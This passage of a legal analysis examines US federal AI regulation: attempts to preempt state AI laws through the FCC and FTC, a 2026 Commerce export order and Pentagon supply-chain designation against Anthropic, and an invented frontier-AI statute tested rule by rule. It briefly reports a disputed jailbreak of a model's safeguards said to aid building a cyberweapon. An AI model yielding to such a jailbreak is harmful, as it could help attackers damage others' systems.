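No court ruled on Commerce's proposal. Trump revoked Biden's order in January 2025, and on January 23 he signed a replacement directing agencies to suspend, revise or rescind actions under the old order that conflicted with his policy (DiResta, 2026, *A Look at the FTC's Current Approach to AI Regulation*). Commerce appears never to have issued a final rule, and a proposed rule is not binding. In March 2026, Ropes & Gray found no significant federal regulation of AI in place (*Examining the Landscape and Limitations of the Federal Push*, 2026).

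The Defense Production Act let the president demand reports but did not require him to demand them from AI developers. A duty based on an old discretionary power can therefore end when a new president takes office, even if its legal basis is sound. The federal arrangement that followed, in Trump's June 2026 order on frontier models, is voluntary and expressly disclaims any licensing requirement, according to Pillsbury (2026).

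### Why displacing state law takes a delegation

Meanwhile, 38 states adopted at least one AI law in 2025. The Trump administration regards these laws as a patchwork that slows American companies, and it first asked Congress to override them. The Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year ban on state AI regulation from a budget bill, and Congress then declined to put a similar ban in the annual defense bill.

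On December 11, 2025, President Trump signed the executive order *Ensuring a National Policy Framework for Artificial Intelligence*. It set up a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws and told the Commerce Department to list the "onerous" ones. It also directed the FCC to consider a national disclosure standard for AI models, and the FTC to explain when federal law overrides state rules on what models produce.

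When federal law overrides state law, lawyers call it preemption. Under the Constitution's Supremacy Clause, a valid federal law prevails over a state law that conflicts with it. Congress can preempt state law explicitly, or by implication if a company cannot obey both laws or if the state law obstructs what Congress was trying to achieve. An agency's rule can also preempt state law, but only because Congress gave the agency power to make the rule.

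Bullock (2025), in *Legal Obstacles to Implementation of the AI Executive Order*, writes that the order "does not, and could not, preempt any state AI laws." A president's order to his own officials is neither a statute nor a rule made under one. If such an order could preempt state laws, a president could repeal any state law with a signature, and the 99–1 vote would have been pointless. The order instead directs officials to look in existing law for the power to preempt. Ropes & Gray point out that even if officials find that power, companies must keep obeying a state law until a court strikes it down.

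The task force can also argue that state AI laws burden interstate commerce. This claim rests on the Constitution, so it requires no delegation. Bullock doubts the argument will work against the best-known laws. In a 2023 case about pork, the Supreme Court held that a state law generally survives such a challenge unless it deliberately favors the state's own businesses, and most state AI laws treat local and outside developers alike.

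Bullock thought the order's threat to withhold federal money had the most potential to influence states. The money comes from a $42.45 billion broadband program, and more than $21 billion of it may be classed as funds for purposes other than building networks. Poorer rural states need such grants more than California does. But six months after the order, states were increasingly regulating AI, according to ABC News' *Trump tried to block state AI regulations* (2026).

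### The FCC and the words "telecommunications service"

The FCC had started asking about state AI laws before the order. In one sentence of an inquiry it opened in September 2025 into obstacles to wired networks, it asked whether state limits on AI might be "effectively prohibiting" telecommunications services. In a parallel proposal on wireless networks, it asked the public to "provide legal theories" for its authority to preempt such laws, as Regulatory Oversight reports. That request suggests the FCC was not confident it had the authority.

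The main candidate for overriding state AI laws is section 253 of the Communications Act. It lets the FCC preempt, only to the extent necessary, a state requirement that prohibits any company from providing a "telecommunications service" or has that effect. If a state barred phone companies from using AI to route calls, the FCC would have a plausible case. A law on how landlords use AI to set rents fits the text much less well, because it doesn't stop a carrier from running its network.

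Twenty-three attorneys general made this objection in December 2025. They listed state laws on AI-set rents, consumer scams and automated decisions, and argued that none was "remotely related" to limiting telecommunications networks, according to Duane Morris' *23 State Attorneys General Urge FCC to Stand Down on AI Preemption*. They added that if section 253 covered state oversight of decisions made by software, the FCC could regulate everything "from self-driving cars to the practice of law," as Broadband Breakfast's *State Attorneys General to FCC* reports. Harold Feld of Public Knowledge, a nonprofit that promotes an open internet, said the question "isn't even a close call." In a report described in Route Fifty's *FCC chair floats preempting state AI laws* (2025), the Congressional Research Service said more cautiously that the FCC can preempt state law only where it has jurisdiction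 over the service, a limit that had already caused disputes over net neutrality.

Section 253 also may not support the disclosure standard in Trump's order. It lets the FCC remove state barriers, but it does not obviously let the agency impose reporting duties on companies that develop AI models. The FCC would therefore need another provision, and the order does not name one. The FCC would be in a weaker position than Biden's Commerce Department, which could at least point to the word "reports."

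After Trump signed the order, FCC Chairman Brendan Carr said the agency would open a proceeding and was "open-minded on where that goes," FedScoop reported. The order gave the FCC 90 days to begin, but Davis Wright Tremaine (2025) notes that the period starts only when Commerce publishes its evaluation of state laws. The FCC does not seem to have begun by mid-July 2026. That month, the FCC (2026) issued a list of its work over the previous year, which includes a proposal on section 253 and wired networks but nothing on AI disclosure.

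### The FTC and the word "deceptive"

The FTC has gone further and drafted a policy statement, which the order gave it 90 days to issue. On July 1, 2026, nearly four months after that deadline, it voted 2–0 to seek comments on the draft. The draft relies on section 5 of the FTC Act, which prohibits "unfair or deceptive acts or practices."

Arnold & Porter's *FTC's Proposed Policy Statement on AI Accuracy and Preemption of State AI Laws* (2026) sets out the argument's two steps. First, AI companies have led customers to expect systems that try to give accurate answers and do what the user asks, so a company that secretly steers its system toward another goal, such as an ideological one, deceives those customers. Mistakes caused by the technology's limits do not count as deception. Second, a state law that pushes companies into such steering conflicts with section 5. Reed Smith's *FTC proposes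 policy prohibiting deceptive steering of AI products and services* quotes the draft's statement that a law requiring an AI firm to deceive its consumers "obviously conflicts" with the section's purpose.

The FTC's main example is Colorado's law on algorithmic discrimination. Suppose a developer sells software that ranks job applicants, and a state makes the developer liable if the rankings unfairly disadvantage a protected group. The developer adjusts the model to reduce that risk. Under the FTC's theory, the developer has misled an employer who expected unadjusted rankings.

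The first step has a sound legal basis. If a company promises neutral rankings and delivers something else, section 5 of the FTC Act probably applies. In *Comment of Bilal Sayyed on the Federal Trade Commission's Proposed Policy Statement*, Sayyed (2026) thought several parts of the draft rested on well-established principles, but he criticized others as a significant departure from the agency's usual framework.

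The second step is much weaker because the developer can tell the employer about the adjustment. Under the draft, truthful disclosure can prevent deception if it is prominent and the company's marketing does not later obscure it. A developer that puts a clear notice on its product could then obey both Colorado law and the FTC, so the laws would not conflict unless the state also demanded secrecy. Arnold & Porter suggest that the FTC could still argue that state laws obstruct section 5 by encouraging changes that are hard to disclose fully. But that argument rests on the difficulty of disclosure, and a court might well answer that the FTC should write clearer guidance on it.

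States have also long enforced their own consumer-protection statutes alongside Section 5, and the FTC regularly works with them. Ropes & Gray expects states to argue that using Section 5 to override state AI laws raises a major question, since the claim is new and the subject is politically and economically significant. Challengers could add that Congress has twice refused to pass such an override. Coal companies and Republican states used the same argument against EPA, and Democratic states could now use it against a deregulatory agency. They may not need it, because the ordinary meaning of "deceptive" already gives the FTC so little support for overriding state laws.

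Finalizing the statement would not strengthen the claim much either. A policy statement explains how an agency intends to use its powers and does not create new law, so the FTC has to show that section 5 itself displaces Colorado's law. A judge would give the FTC's view Skidmore weight at most, and less because the agency has a history of working alongside the states and took up the question on a president's instructions.

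Several groups opposed the draft. The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), a privacy group, told the FTC that it had no authority to preempt state law. In *EFF Joins Call for FTC to Drop Its Disastrous AI Policy Proposal* (2026), Noble and Tsukayama of the Electronic Frontier Foundation objected to the government acting as "the arbiter of truth." The most telling criticism is probably in *R Street Comment on FTC "Policy Statement Addressing AI Accuracy"* (2026), because the R Street Institute shares the administration's dislike of state AI laws. The institute still argued that section 5 "is not a blank check" for policing what algorithms produce, and that dividing power between Washington and the states is ultimately Congress's job.

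The courts have not tested the theory. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over Colorado's law and the Justice Department joined the case, but before any judge ruled, Colorado replaced the law in May 2026 with a milder one based on notices to consumers. The FTC also criticizes the new version in its draft statement. The statement was still a proposal on November 29, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI Laws* (2026).

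### How Congress could settle it

The FCC and FTC are trying to override state AI laws by interpreting existing statutes, but Congress could do so explicitly. One section of the FRONTIER Act would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers for risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reports. States could still regulate businesses that use AI, protect children and apply their general laws. The section would make clear that Congress meant to displace some state law, leaving courts to decide only how much.

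The bill's reach is still disputed. Doug Fiefia, a Republican legislator in Utah, wants states to keep control of issues such as deepfakes and fraud while the federal government handles catastrophic risks. At a panel on December 1, he criticized the bill's three-year override, saying that "three years is a lifetime in AI" (Keith 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). Representative Trahan, one of the bill's two sponsors, proposed in November to make the federal rules a minimum, so that states could keep more protective laws.

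That version would raise a new question of interpretation, because it wouldn't always be clear which law was more protective. One state might require audits every year, for example, while the federal law required stricter audits every two years. If Congress didn't say who decides, judges would, perhaps differently in different parts of the country. If Congress wanted the Commerce Department to decide, it would have to say so in the act.

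## Two 2026 actions against Anthropic: the export order and the supply-chain designation

The Biden reporting rule and the FTC's draft statement would each have covered many companies, and both agencies asked for public comments first. In 2026 the government twice skipped public comment and used national-security laws against a single AI developer, Anthropic. In March the Defense Department, which now calls itself the Department of War, labeled the company a supply-chain risk. In June the Commerce Department issued an export order restricting Anthropic's two most powerful models. Courts have disagreed in their rulings on the label, but none appears to have ruled on the export order.

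### The letter of June 12

At 5:21 p.m. on Friday, June 12, Anthropic received a letter from the Commerce Department requiring a license before any foreign national, including Anthropic's own employees, could use Claude Fable 5 or Claude Mythos 5 inside or outside the United States. Anthropic could not reliably sort its users by nationality, so it withdrew both models from everyone within hours, according to *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein 2026). Commerce lifted the restriction 19 days later, on July 1, as suddenly as it had imposed it, according to the think tank CEPA.

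Commerce relied on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, its main authority over exports of civilian goods and technology that also have military uses. The department's rules under the act, the Export Administration Regulations, let it send a company an "is informed" letter, which imposes a license requirement immediately and without public comment. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* notes that Commerce has used such letters fairly regularly to stop sales of chips and chipmaking equipment to particular buyers in China, but calls the breadth of the Anthropic letter unprecedented.

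Bloomberg published the letter on June 16. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* identifies two provisions that it cited:

- Section 744.22 of the regulations covers military-intelligence uses by users from a list of countries that includes Russia, China and Venezuela.
- Section 4817(b)(1) of title 50, which is part of the act, provides for "interim controls" on emerging technology essential to national security.

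The regulation is a poor fit for the order. The letter did not identify a military-intelligence use, and it covered foreign nationals of every country, so it also cut off people such as Canadian accountants who wanted help with spreadsheets. The power to impose interim controls is a better fit, because Congress wrote it for new technology and did not tie it to a list of countries.

The two sides disagree about what prompted the letter. David Sacks, the former White House AI czar, said that a trusted partner of both Anthropic and the government had found a jailbreak, a way around Fable's safeguards, that could help someone build a working cyberweapon. He said that the administration asked Anthropic to fix the problem or withdraw the model, and that Anthropic refused. Anthropic said that the jailbreak was narrow and had exposed only a few minor vulnerabilities, which the government already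 knew about and other public models could also find.

### Whether using a model is an export

The act gives Commerce power over exports, so the order was lawful only if a foreigner's use of a model counts as an export. Rozenshtein, a law professor, distinguishes three things Commerce might have been trying to control.

| Target | Fit with export law | People affected |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Good, because the weights are the technology itself | Foreign employees of Anthropic, since the weights never leave its servers |
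| Dangerous answers, such as instructions for a cyberattack | Arguable, because the regulations cover "information necessary" to develop or use controlled items | Foreign users who get such answers |
| Any use of the running model | Doubtful, because export controls have not traditionally covered remote use of software | Every foreign user |

The letter targeted "sending or taking" the model out of the country and releasing it to a foreign national. Sending is hard to prove when the weights stay where they are. The argument about release depends on the rule for "deemed exports," which treats releasing controlled technology or source code to a foreign national inside the United States as an export to that person's home country. For example, an engineer who gives controlled blueprints to a visiting foreign colleague has exported them. Commerce would have to show that a foreign national who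 asks the model a question and reads the answer has received the model's technology.

Commerce's earlier statements suggest that using Fable does not release technology to the user. In a 2016 rule, it explained that briefly seeing an item is not necessarily a release, and that "potential access" to technology is not a release because it doesn't reveal the technology. It also classified cloud computing as a service outside the regulations. A Fable user never sees the weights, the architecture or the source code, and the Harvard Law Review essay calls treating the exchange as a release "a considerable stretch".

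According to the essay, Commerce will probably reply that foreign companies can copy a model through distillation, which means asking it a huge number of questions and training their own model on the answers. The essay compares this to ordinary software. Programmers write source code, which people can read, and computers run object code, which people mostly can't. An expert can sometimes reconstruct source code from object code, yet the regulations expressly exclude object code from the deemed-export rule. If object code does not count as a release despite the possibility of laborious copying, it is hard to see why distillation should make a model count as one.

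That comparison helps Anthropic but doesn't settle the matter. Reverse engineering is slow and inefficient, whereas Anthropic itself has often warned that Chinese developers such as DeepSeek have extracted abilities from its models through distillation. But distillation requires many questions, so the risk would more easily justify limiting how many questions a foreign customer may ask than banning questions altogether.

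Commerce would also struggle to defend the order by arguing that the models could give dangerous answers. The letter named the two models, not any category of output, and it did not say which controlled items the outputs would help someone develop. The answers did not exist yet, so access to them was only potential. Rozenshtein thinks a ban on all foreign use would therefore depend on whether Anthropic's filters were too weak to stop the dangerous answers, which the two sides disputed.

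Anthropic had another possible defense, because the regulations exempt software that a company has already distributed widely. This defense is strongest if Commerce is right that letting someone use a model releases its technology, because Anthropic had then arguably released that technology to the public before the letter arrived.

In January 2026 the House of Representatives passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export controls to foreigners' remote use of controlled American technology. Rozenshtein reads the vote as a sign that the House doubted that existing law covered such use. The inference is reasonable but not conclusive, since legislators sometimes pass bills to confirm a power an agency already has.

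### The missing consultation

On June 18, two Democratic and two Republican House members wrote to Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick. In their letter, *Recent Application of Export Administration Regulations* (2026), they asked whether Commerce had completed the interagency and public notice process that they read the act as requiring before the department identifies a model as an emerging technology. They also asked what facts supported the finding of a risk of military-intelligence use, whether unrestricted models had the same capability, and who would decide when to restore access.

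They wanted a response by June 26. Commerce does not appear to have published one, and it lifted the order on July 1.

Commerce's letter was secret and came without warning, so the department almost certainly did not give public notice about these two models. Its best defense would be that the control was "interim," since a power to impose temporary controls would be of little use if Commerce first had to finish the process that permanent controls require. But that defense gets weaker with time, and the letter set no end date to make the control clearly temporary. The defense also would not explain a failure to consult other departments, which can be done in private within days. It is not known whether that consultation took place.

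### How a court might have judged the order

A developer who challenges an ordinary rule can rely on section 706 of the APA, which is the basis of Loper Bright. The Export Control Reform Act removes that option by exempting Commerce's actions under it from most of the APA, including the rulemaking steps and the sections on judicial review. Courts can still hear constitutional claims and claims that an official acted entirely outside the law, but the second kind is much harder to win. In the separate lawsuit over the supply-chain designation, Anthropic won on nearly everything except its claim that the president had acted without any legal authority. It had to show that he clearly exceeded his powers, and the judge found that passing references to procurement statutes were not enough.

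If a court did interpret the act, Loper Bright suggests it would respect the discretion Congress gave Commerce but decide questions of law itself. Congress seems to have given Commerce a good deal of discretion over which emerging technologies are essential to national security. Whether remote use counts as an export looks like a question of law, so a judge would seek the best reading of the act as of 2018. By then, businesses had been renting software over the internet for years and Commerce had treated cloud computing as a service, which makes it less likely that Congress meant "export" to include remote use.

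Loper Bright only concerned statutes, but the crucial word "release" also appears in Commerce's regulations. Judges may still defer to an agency's reasonable reading of its own unclear regulation, under a doctrine that the Supreme Court narrowed but kept in 2019. Commerce would have trouble using that doctrine here, because its reading in the letter contradicts what it wrote in 2016.

The order also has some features that trigger the major questions doctrine. Rozenshtein writes that nobody had enforced export controls against access to an AI model before. The claimed power would also change Commerce's role. An office that reviews shipments abroad would decide whether Americans could use a product at home, because a developer that can't check its users' nationality has to withdraw the product from everyone. The economic stakes are harder to judge, because the order affected two models from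 one company for less than three weeks, but the same reading of Commerce's authority would cover every frontier model served over the internet.

However, the doctrine would probably not decide the case, because six justices would read a foreign-affairs statute using ordinary methods of interpretation. The government could argue that export controls are meant to keep cyberweapons from foreign adversaries. A challenger would do better to argue that the order was far broader than the regulation it cited and that nobody had exported anything.

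Commerce might have used another statute, but the alternatives seem weaker. IEEPA, the emergency law from the tariff case, covers some dealings with foreigners that are not exports, and the Treasury Department has used it to restrict cloud services for Russia. But IEEPA forbids controls on "informational materials," which arguably include a language model's answers. Commerce could also have put model weights on its public list of controlled items, as the Biden administration had done, but the Trump administration had announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the Biden rule.

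### Why the order never got a ruling

Legion LegalTech, an Anthropic customer that had built its platform on Fable 5, sued over the export order in federal court in Washington on June 23. It asked a judge to vacate the order and said it would seek an injunction, The Next Web (2026) reported. Legion argued that the order exceeded the Export Control Reform Act and that the company had a contractual right to use the model, according to MLex's *Anthropic customer Legion LegalTech sues US* (2026).

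Commerce restored access eight days later. No court appears to have ruled on the order. Once the government withdraws a restriction, judges often dismiss the case because there is nothing left to stop. A plaintiff can reply that the government might reimpose it, and courts place a heavy burden on a defendant who claims it won't. But a customer has less reason to pay for that litigation once its access is restored.

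Anthropic had practical reasons to negotiate instead of suing. The exemption from the APA removed its best claims, both models earned nothing while offline, and Commerce could lift the order with another letter. The company would also need the department's goodwill for later models. Speed alone doesn't explain the choice, since Anthropic won a preliminary injunction against the supply-chain designation in California 17 days after suing, slightly less time than the export order lasted. The main difference was probably that Anthropic had a weaker case against the export order. Rozenshtein, who had filed a brief supporting Anthropic in the designation litigation, called the designation "legally dubious" but thought the export order had at least a plausible legal framework.

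### The dispute with the Pentagon

American defense agencies had used Claude since 2024 under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans, among other uses. In fall 2025 the Defense Department asked Anthropic to accept "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic kept those two prohibitions but dropped most of its other restrictions. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said by email that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and he offered to help the department move to another supplier.

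On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it did not, he said, he would designate it a supply-chain risk, or he might instead use the Defense Production Act, the law behind Biden's reporting rule, to make it supply Claude without restrictions. The department was considering whether to treat the same company as a threat to national security or as essential to it.

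Amodei publicly refused on February 26. The next day, President Trump posted on Truth Social that every federal agency must stop using Anthropic's technology. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted on X that he was directing the department to make the designation, and that no company doing business with the military could conduct "any commercial activity with Anthropic." The formal paperwork followed on March 3. It relied on two statutes whose designations are challenged in different courts, so on March 9 Anthropic sued in California over one designation and petitioned the D.C. Circuit over the other.

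### The California ruling

The California case concerned a 2010 law that lets the defense secretary keep a supplier out of sensitive national-security systems. On August 27 a federal judge vacated the designation made under that law. The *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, 2026) gives reasons that cover most of the legal grounds for challenging agency power.

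The law defines a supply-chain risk as the danger that an "adversary" will sabotage a covered system, maliciously add unwanted functions to it or otherwise subvert it. The department argued that Anthropic met this definition because its contract terms amounted to a veto over military operations. The judge read the definition as covering covert acts such as hiding malicious code, not a supplier's open insistence on its terms. She called the department's reading "breathtakingly broad" because it would let the secretary apply the label to any supplier he found too difficult to trust. The government's lawyers conceded that Hegseth's ban on all commercial dealings had no statutory basis.

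The law also requires the secretary to determine in writing that less intrusive measures are not reasonably available, and to explain to Congress which ones he considered. Hegseth asserted that no less intrusive measures were reasonably available, but the record contained no discussion of alternatives. The department's regulations require a risk assessment from the under secretary for intelligence, but Emil Michael, the under secretary for research, provided it while he was negotiating the contract with Anthropic.

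The judge found the decision arbitrary partly because the reasons for it kept changing. Michael's assessment, a four-page memo, warned that Anthropic could disable or alter Claude in the middle of an operation. Anthropic submitted evidence that it could not see, change or shut down a model once the department had installed it, and the government offered nothing to contradict this. The government's lawyers then argued that the real danger was a maliciously altered future version, but the department tests each new version and decides whether to install it. On March 4, the day after the formal determination, Michael emailed Amodei that the two sides were "very close" to a deal, which seems inconsistent with suspecting Anthropic of sabotage.

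Two constitutional claims also succeeded. The judge held that the government violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism. She relied heavily on officials' words, including Hegseth's reference to a "master class in arrogance" and the memo's complaint about the company's increasingly hostile manner in the press. She also held that the Fifth Amendment entitled Anthropic to notice and a chance to respond before the government barred it from federal work. With that chance, the company could have cleared up the mistake about remote access in a day or two.

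The government's lawyers argued mainly that Anthropic had lost the department's trust by questioning how the military used Claude. They said the military has to rely on a developer's good faith because AI models are opaque. Lawfare describes a related concern that the company might build undisclosed limits into its products to enforce its own views. The lawyers called the department's judgment about Anthropic a prediction about national security, on which courts should be most deferential. They added that the department would have seen the same risk if Anthropic had refused silently, and that it would hardly have kept negotiating if it had wanted to punish speech.

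Opaque models are a legitimate concern because testing can miss hidden behavior. But that concern applies to every AI supplier, and the government conceded that Anthropic's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. The ruling does not require the Pentagon to buy Claude. The Pentagon can end the contract by ordinary means and choose a developer whose terms it prefers.

### The D.C. Circuit ruling

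The government did much better with the second designation, which relied on the Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018. In April the D.C. Circuit declined to suspend the designation while it considered the case. The judges weighed what they called a "relatively contained risk of financial harm to a single private company" against judicial control of how the military obtains AI during a war. At the May argument, Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson called Hegseth's decision "a spectacular overreach" and said she saw no evidence of malice, as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

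Judges Gregory Katsas and Neomi Rao outvoted her on September 25 and upheld the designation. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* quotes their conclusion that the secretary "did not transgress any limits on his authority" under the act or the Constitution, because it was his responsibility to balance the risks of a new technology. Bot Mutiny's blog post *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which quotes the opinion, reports that they found "ample support" for his view that keeping Claude in the department's systems was a risk the act covered.

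The two rulings can formally coexist because the statutes are different. But they rest on much the same facts, which the courts approached differently. The California judge started with the legal question of what kind of conduct the law covers, while the D.C. Circuit majority put more weight on the secretary's assessment of danger. Loper Bright doesn't stop judges from deferring on facts or predictions, and they have long done so on national security. An official who can present a disputed definition as a prediction about risk may therefore regain much of the deference agencies lost in 2024.

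On October 13 Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the case. It argues that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors without any evidence of bad motive (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026), and that he skipped the notice and chance to respond that Congress required. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks the full court will probably rehear the case, because it has reversed rulings for the executive in three major cases since 2018. The request was still pending in November. The government's appeal of the California injunction had been on hold in the Ninth Circuit until the D.C. Circuit ruled. Unless one of these courts changes the result, the Pentagon may keep Claude out of its own systems but may not order its contractors to boycott the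 company.

### A voluntary review with a license behind it

About ten days before the export order, Trump signed Executive Order 14409. It called for a voluntary framework under which developers would give the government access to their most advanced models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement. The president needs no delegation from Congress to invite companies to cooperate, because they can refuse. The administration has not published the framework, and Conner lists several basic unanswered questions, including which models it covers and whether participating developers may share a model with other governments.

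The argument that this works as licensing depends on what happened in June. Officials first tried and failed to get Anthropic to pause the release of its new models, according to an Axios report quoted in Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. Commerce then sent its letter. Transformer concluded that a developer now needs the government's permission to release a frontier model. OpenAI later limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, Conner reports. Developers that saw Anthropic lose its two best products overnight have good reason to treat a government request as an instruction.

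Unlike a licensing law, which normally forbids release until the agency approves, Order 14409 still lets a developer release first and take the risk. A license also comes with criteria, deadlines and a right to appeal, and the framework isn't known to provide any of these. In those respects, the present system is less burdensome than a license for a company in favor with the administration and possibly worse for one that isn't. In *Mythos and Fable can make us all safer*, another Transformer article, a supporter of AI oversight called export control the fastest and "least answerable" instrument the government had.

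The administration can fairly say that Congress has given it no better tool. If officials learn that a public model can help build a cyberweapon, they can't wait for a rulemaking. Just Security similarly argues that Commerce may have no option except one-off private directives unless the government is willing to consider broader safety rules. Amodei himself had argued days before the letter that the government should be able to block a dangerous model, as long as outside experts assessed it and the law guarded against political favoritism.

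### Can courts review pressure?

The APA lets courts review final agency action, meaning action that completes the agency's decision-making and has legal consequences. The California ruling treated even Hegseth's post on X as final. The post said "effective immediately," it came from the head of the department, and he could enforce it by quietly declining to hire contractors who ignored it. The government argued that he could not have meant the boycott literally because he had no power to order one. The judge replied that courts could then never review orders issued without authority, the orders that most need review.

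The same ruling shows that review can depend on whether an agency's action is final. Many agencies cut off Claude after the president's post. The judge ruled against eight civilian agencies, including the Treasury and the State Department, under an APA provision on unauthorized orders, because they had ordered an end to its use. She ruled for five others on that claim, including NASA and the Department of Veterans Affairs, because the record did not show that their steps were final. A suspension "until further guidance" can cost a supplier as much as a termination while it lasts, and it is harder to challenge.

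A private request is even harder for courts to review, because a company that complies can leave a judge with nothing to set aside. Suppose Anthropic had accepted the Pentagon's terms by the February 27 deadline and Hegseth had then dropped his threat. (He might not have, since the government later told the California court that it feared tampering whatever the contract said.) A judge would have had no designation to vacate, only a contract that the company had signed. Similarly, if Anthropic had paused its models in June when officials asked, Commerce would not have needed to send a letter. The threats did matter in court as evidence. Hegseth's talk of the Defense Production Act helped convince the judge that he didn't really consider Anthropic a saboteur.

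The Constitution offers some protection where the APA doesn't. In *National Rifle Association v. Vullo* (2024), which the California ruling cites, the Supreme Court held that officials may not suppress speech by pressuring businesses that deal with the speaker. That helps a company that officials punish for criticizing them, but it helps much less when an official asks a developer to delay a model for safety reasons, because that dispute may not involve speech.

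Congress could let courts review more of this pressure. It could require officials to put any request to delay or restrict a model in writing, with reasons, and let the developer challenge the request as if it were an order. That would slow some cooperation that both sides want, and officials could still make informal requests by phone. But a developer that refused a request would at least know what the government could lawfully do next.

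## A broadly worded frontier AI statute, tested clause by clause

After the export order against Anthropic, LawAI, a think tank that studies AI law, called federal legislation on the most advanced AI systems "an urgent necessity." Mark and Scher (2025), in *Governing AI R&D*, had already concluded from the case law that the major questions doctrine, among other rules, would require Congress to pass a new statute before the government could make developers get approval to train or release frontier models. But a new statute would not end the legal disputes, because judges would compare every later rule with the words Congress chose.

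### One sentence of power

The following statute is invented:

> The Secretary of Commerce shall issue such rules as are necessary to prevent unreasonable risk to public safety from frontier models. A developer that breaks a rule is liable for a civil penalty.

The act has no definitions, findings or list of powers. It would probably survive a nondelegation challenge at the present Supreme Court, so a developer would do better to attack individual rules. Suppose Commerce issues four:

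- Every model trained with more than 10^26 operations counts as a frontier model.
- Developers must test frontier models for dangerous abilities and send Commerce the results.
- Nobody may release a frontier model without a license from Commerce.
- Commerce may order a developer to stop a training run that it considers too dangerous.

For any of these, Commerce would first have to show a significant risk. In the 1980 benzene case, a statute let the workplace safety agency set standards "reasonably necessary or appropriate" for safe employment, and the agency cut the limit on benzene in workplace air from ten parts per million to one. The Supreme Court set the new limit aside, and the lead opinion reasoned that the agency had not found a significant risk at the old one. Commerce therefore could not simply assert that powerful models are dangerous. But the opinion did not demand scientific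 certainty, so Commerce could rely on test results and expert forecasts before any model had caused a disaster.

With that finding made, the compute threshold faces the objection that "frontier" describes what a model can do, not how much computation went into it. Since Loper Bright, judges decide independently what the word means. Commerce's best answer is to concede the point and defend the threshold as a choice about which frontier models need rules. The phrase "such rules as are necessary" arguably leaves that choice to the agency, although "necessary" is stricter than "appropriate."

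This answer works only if every model above the threshold is clearly at the frontier. Commerce would therefore be wise to set the number higher than its engineers would like, and accept that some dangerous smaller models will escape. I'd put the chance that a cautious threshold survives at about 75 percent, and the chance for one that also catches last year's models at about even. (These odds, and the ones below, are rough guesses about the present Supreme Court. Nobody has win rates for a statute like this.)

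The testing and reporting rule is the most likely to survive a court challenge, at about 90 percent. Commerce can't tell which risks are unreasonable without seeing test results, and agencies routinely collect information from companies, so a developer would probably lose by arguing that a report doesn't prevent anything. A challenge to a specific requirement is more promising. If Commerce demanded a developer's complete training data when a summary would do, a judge could find that demand arbitrary. Commerce would then have to narrow the demand or justify it better, but would keep the rest of the rule.

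The license is much more likely to fail. Commerce would argue that "prevent" suggests action before the harm occurs, and that a developer that publishes a model's weights can't take them back. But the act doesn't mention permission, applications or refusals. Mark and Scher offer aircraft certification, drug approval and nuclear licensing as models for AI approval. Those examples weaken Commerce's case, because in each one Congress wrote the approval requirement into the statute.

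A developer could add that the act authorizes only "rules," whereas the APA classifies a decision on a license as an "order." This argument is weaker, because Commerce would create the licensing requirement by rule. The requirement has perhaps a 25 percent chance of surviving. Commerce would need the three justices who reject the doctrine and two of Roberts, Barrett and Kavanaugh. That is possible because the act is at least about frontier AI, whereas the emergency statute in the tariff case was not about tariffs.

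The power to stop training has all the license's problems, plus a textual one. The act covers risk "from frontier models," and an unfinished model may not be one yet. If a developer plans a run of 1.2 × 10^26 operations, the model does not cross Commerce's threshold until the run is about 83 percent complete. Commerce would reply that preventing a risk includes preventing the model that would create it. A stop order also singles out one company, which has a right to notice and a chance to respond, as the California judge held in Anthropic's case. Commerce could offer a quick hearing, but that would not give it authority the act doesn't grant. I'd give this rule about a 10 percent chance.

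### The same powers, named

Congress could avoid much of this trouble with about a page of drafting. This version is also invented:

> (a) "Frontier model" means a general-purpose AI model among the most capable in existence, as the Secretary defines the term by rule. The Secretary shall set a compute threshold and may add other measures of ability.
>
> (b) The Secretary may by rule require developers of frontier models to (1) test them for dangerous abilities, (2) report the results and any serious incidents, (3) protect them from theft, and (4) obtain a license before releasing one outside the company.
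>
> (c) The Secretary shall decide each license application within 60 days, and shall grant it unless release would create an unreasonable risk to public safety that license conditions cannot adequately reduce.
>
> (d) The Secretary may order a developer to suspend a training run for up to 30 days after finding in writing that the run poses an imminent risk of mass deaths. The developer may respond before the order takes effect, or within three days afterward if waiting would be dangerous. Only a court may extend the order.
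>
> (e) In using these powers, the Secretary shall weigh the severity of a harm, its likelihood, the cost of precautions and the benefits of the model. The Secretary may not act because of opinions that a developer or a model expresses.
>
> (f) The Secretary shall review the compute threshold every year and publish a reasoned decision to change or keep it.

Clause (a) expressly lets Commerce define "frontier," so a developer slightly over the threshold would have to challenge the department's reasons for choosing that number instead of its reading of the word.

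The license gains the most, since the reporting rule was already fairly safe. Clause (b)(4) should satisfy Gorsuch's demand for a clear statement, and clause (c) supplies the criteria and deadline that Barrett and Kagan would expect with such a power. Disputes would then mostly concern individual license refusals. A developer might argue that Commerce overstated the danger or never considered a condition that would have addressed it, such as releasing the model only to vetted customers.

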